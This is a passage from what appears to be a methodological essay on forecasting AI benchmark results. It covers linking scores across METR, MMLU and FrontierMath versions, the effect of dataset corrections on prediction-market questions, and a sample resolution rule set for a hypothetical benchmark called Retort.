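*g*(new score) = *α* + *β* × *g*(old score)

where *g* converts the scores to a suitable scale, such as the logarithm for METR's time horizons. If *β* is 1, the new version just shifts every score by the same amount on that scale. The linking example given earlier for a test with new questions each year assumed this, because one model can reveal a shift but not a change in slope.

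Costa compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's original and expanded task suites and estimated a *β* of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If we take the estimate at face value, a tenfold increase in horizon on the old suite corresponds to a sixteenfold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. A forecaster who extended the old trend would then predict too low a horizon on the new suite, even if she were right about how fast models improve.

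Seven systems are too few to be confident of that. The interval nearly includes 1, and the method treats the old horizons as exact although they are quite uncertain. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 31 systems for a comparison like METR's and 23 for a comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both figures assume scores as noisy and as widely spread as those in the existing data. Choosing systems with a wider range of scores could reduce the number needed.

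A 10% error in the slope is worth detecting for a long forecast. Five doublings on the old scale would be 5.5 on the new one, so a system's horizon would be about 1.4 times as long as a simple shift implies.

The choice of scale also affects the slope. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.976 on the logistic scale but 1.312 in plain percentages. If a new version is harder by one logistic unit, a score of 50% falls to 27% and a score of 90% falls to 77%, so a gap of 40 points becomes 50. In percentages, the new version appears to stretch differences in ability, but on the logistic scale it lowers every score by the same amount. MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different skills, and no conversion can correct for that.

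The audit also shows the risk of relying on a single evaluator. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme, so any fault in METR's tasks could affect all 52. METR's share is so large partly because Costa chose the systems with the original aim of comparing METR's horizons with training compute.

### Forecasts open when FrontierMath changed

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, people were still forecasting scores on it. Manifold's question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which was about the end of 2026, would settle on an updated version if Epoch AI released one "with comparable difficulty".

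It isn't clear whether the corrected version meets that condition. Most of the mathematics is the same, which suggests comparable difficulty, but models score far higher because fewer correct answers are now marked wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, which is already in the top range of 90% or more. On version 1, where 38% of the problems are faulty, a perfect solver could expect to score only about 62%. At one point, traders gave a 4% chance to the top range and a 35% chance to a score of at least 70%. The outcome could therefore depend more on the wording of one clause than on a year of progress in AI.

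Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* used a simpler rule, counting the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. Four days after the correction, traders put the chance of the top score reaching 80% at about 99% for both Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4. They evidently assumed that version 2 would count.

The third case is a bet on Tiers 1 to 3 with a nearer deadline, 30 June 2026. Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath* reproduces the bet's rules, which use Epoch AI's leaderboard as the source. A score of 70% was nearly out of reach on version 1 but became achievable 18 days before the deadline.

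Forecasters could have converted roughly between the versions. If models get no credit on the faulty problems, and the repaired ones are about as hard as the rest, then a Tier 4 score on version 1 is 62% of the score on version 2, and a forecast of 50% on version 1 becomes 81% on version 2. This conversion multiplies the percentage, whereas a harder set of sound problems would shift scores on the logistic scale. The right conversion depends on why the versions differ, so it would be risky to write a formula into the question before anyone knows the reason.

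A safer rule is to name the dataset version and let the evaluator drop faulty problems but not replace them. The evaluator then calculates every system's score from the remaining problems. Specialists should judge disputed problems without knowing which systems solved them. Otherwise, they may be tempted to examine only the problems that a favoured model failed.

### Giving a new dataset a past

The makers of a new dataset can give forecasters a trend by running older models on it under the same protocol. Suppose the best models from late 2024, late 2025 and late 2026 score 14%, 30% and 52% on Retort. On the logistic scale, these scores are −1.82, −0.85 and 0.08, a rise of about 0.95 a year. If the trend continues, the best score in late 2027 will be about 74%.

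This method needs models that the makers can still run. Epoch AI has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher because their developers used them only internally, and companies also retire public models. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are the safest to archive. But they may lag behind the best closed models, so the makers should also run those while they can.

Very low scores also provide little information about the trend. A model that solves 10 of the 400 Retort problems instead of 4 gains 0.93 logistic units, as much as a year's progress in the example, but the six extra problems could easily be due to chance. Formatting errors can lower scores further. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing should yield 25%, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% because it often failed to give its answer in the required form. The software around a model also affects weaker models more. If it suits new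 models better than old ones, progress will look faster than it was. The makers should read some of the old models' failures before using those models' scores.

Leaks can also distort the later end of the trend, because they help only the later models. The dataset's makers should record each model's training cutoff beside its score, so that anyone can compare the cutoff with the date of a leak. Epoch AI makes this kind of check for the Erdős problems.

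### A complete question for Retort

The question below limits spending to $20 per problem, or $8,000 per run. The evaluator tests five systems once, then runs the leader three more times. Only the three later runs count, because the leader may have been lucky in the first. The eight runs cost at most $64,000. Both organisations in the rules are imaginary.

> **What percentage of Retort version 1 will the best publicly available AI system solve, among systems released by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027?**
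>
> 1. *Version.* Retort version 1 is the set of 400 problems and answers in the file whose hash the makers published on 1 December 2026.
> 2. *Systems.* The evaluator tests the newest flagship model from each of the five developers that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the deadline. If the index no longer exists, the evaluator names five developers before testing begins. A system qualifies only if members of the public could buy or download it by the deadline.
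> 3. *Protocol.* Each system gets one attempt per problem, with the makers' published prompt and software, at the highest reasoning setting on public sale. It can run Python but can't use the internet. The software preserves the model's reasoning between steps if the developer offers that feature.
> 4. *Budget.* Each attempt may cost up to $20 at public prices and last up to four hours. An attempt that reaches either limit counts as a failure. If a technical fault interrupts an attempt, the evaluator repeats it up to three times, and counts it as a failure if every repeat is also interrupted.
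> 5. *Evaluator.* The Assay Institute runs every test. It tests each system once and runs the highest scorer three more times. The answer is the average of those three runs, rounded to one decimal place. Scores from developers don't count.
> 6. *Deadlines.* The institute publishes provisional results by 31 January 2028, accepts objections until 29 February and publishes the final answer by 31 March. Later corrections don't change the answer.
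> 7. *Errors.* Two chemists who don't know which systems solved a disputed problem decide whether it is faulty, and a third settles any disagreement. The institute drops faulty problems for every system and calculates the percentages from the rest.
> 8. *Leaks and cheating.* The institute also drops, for every system, any problem whose answer became public before the latest training cutoff among the five systems. If a system obtains an answer from the grading files or gets around the internet block, that attempt counts as a failure.
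> 9. *Revision.* This question uses version 1 even if the makers release another version of Retort.
> 10. *Withdrawal.* If the institute can't finish by 31 March 2028, the Crucible Trust, which holds a sealed copy of the file, runs the test under the same rules by 30 June. The question is void only if neither organisation finishes or fewer than 200 problems remain.
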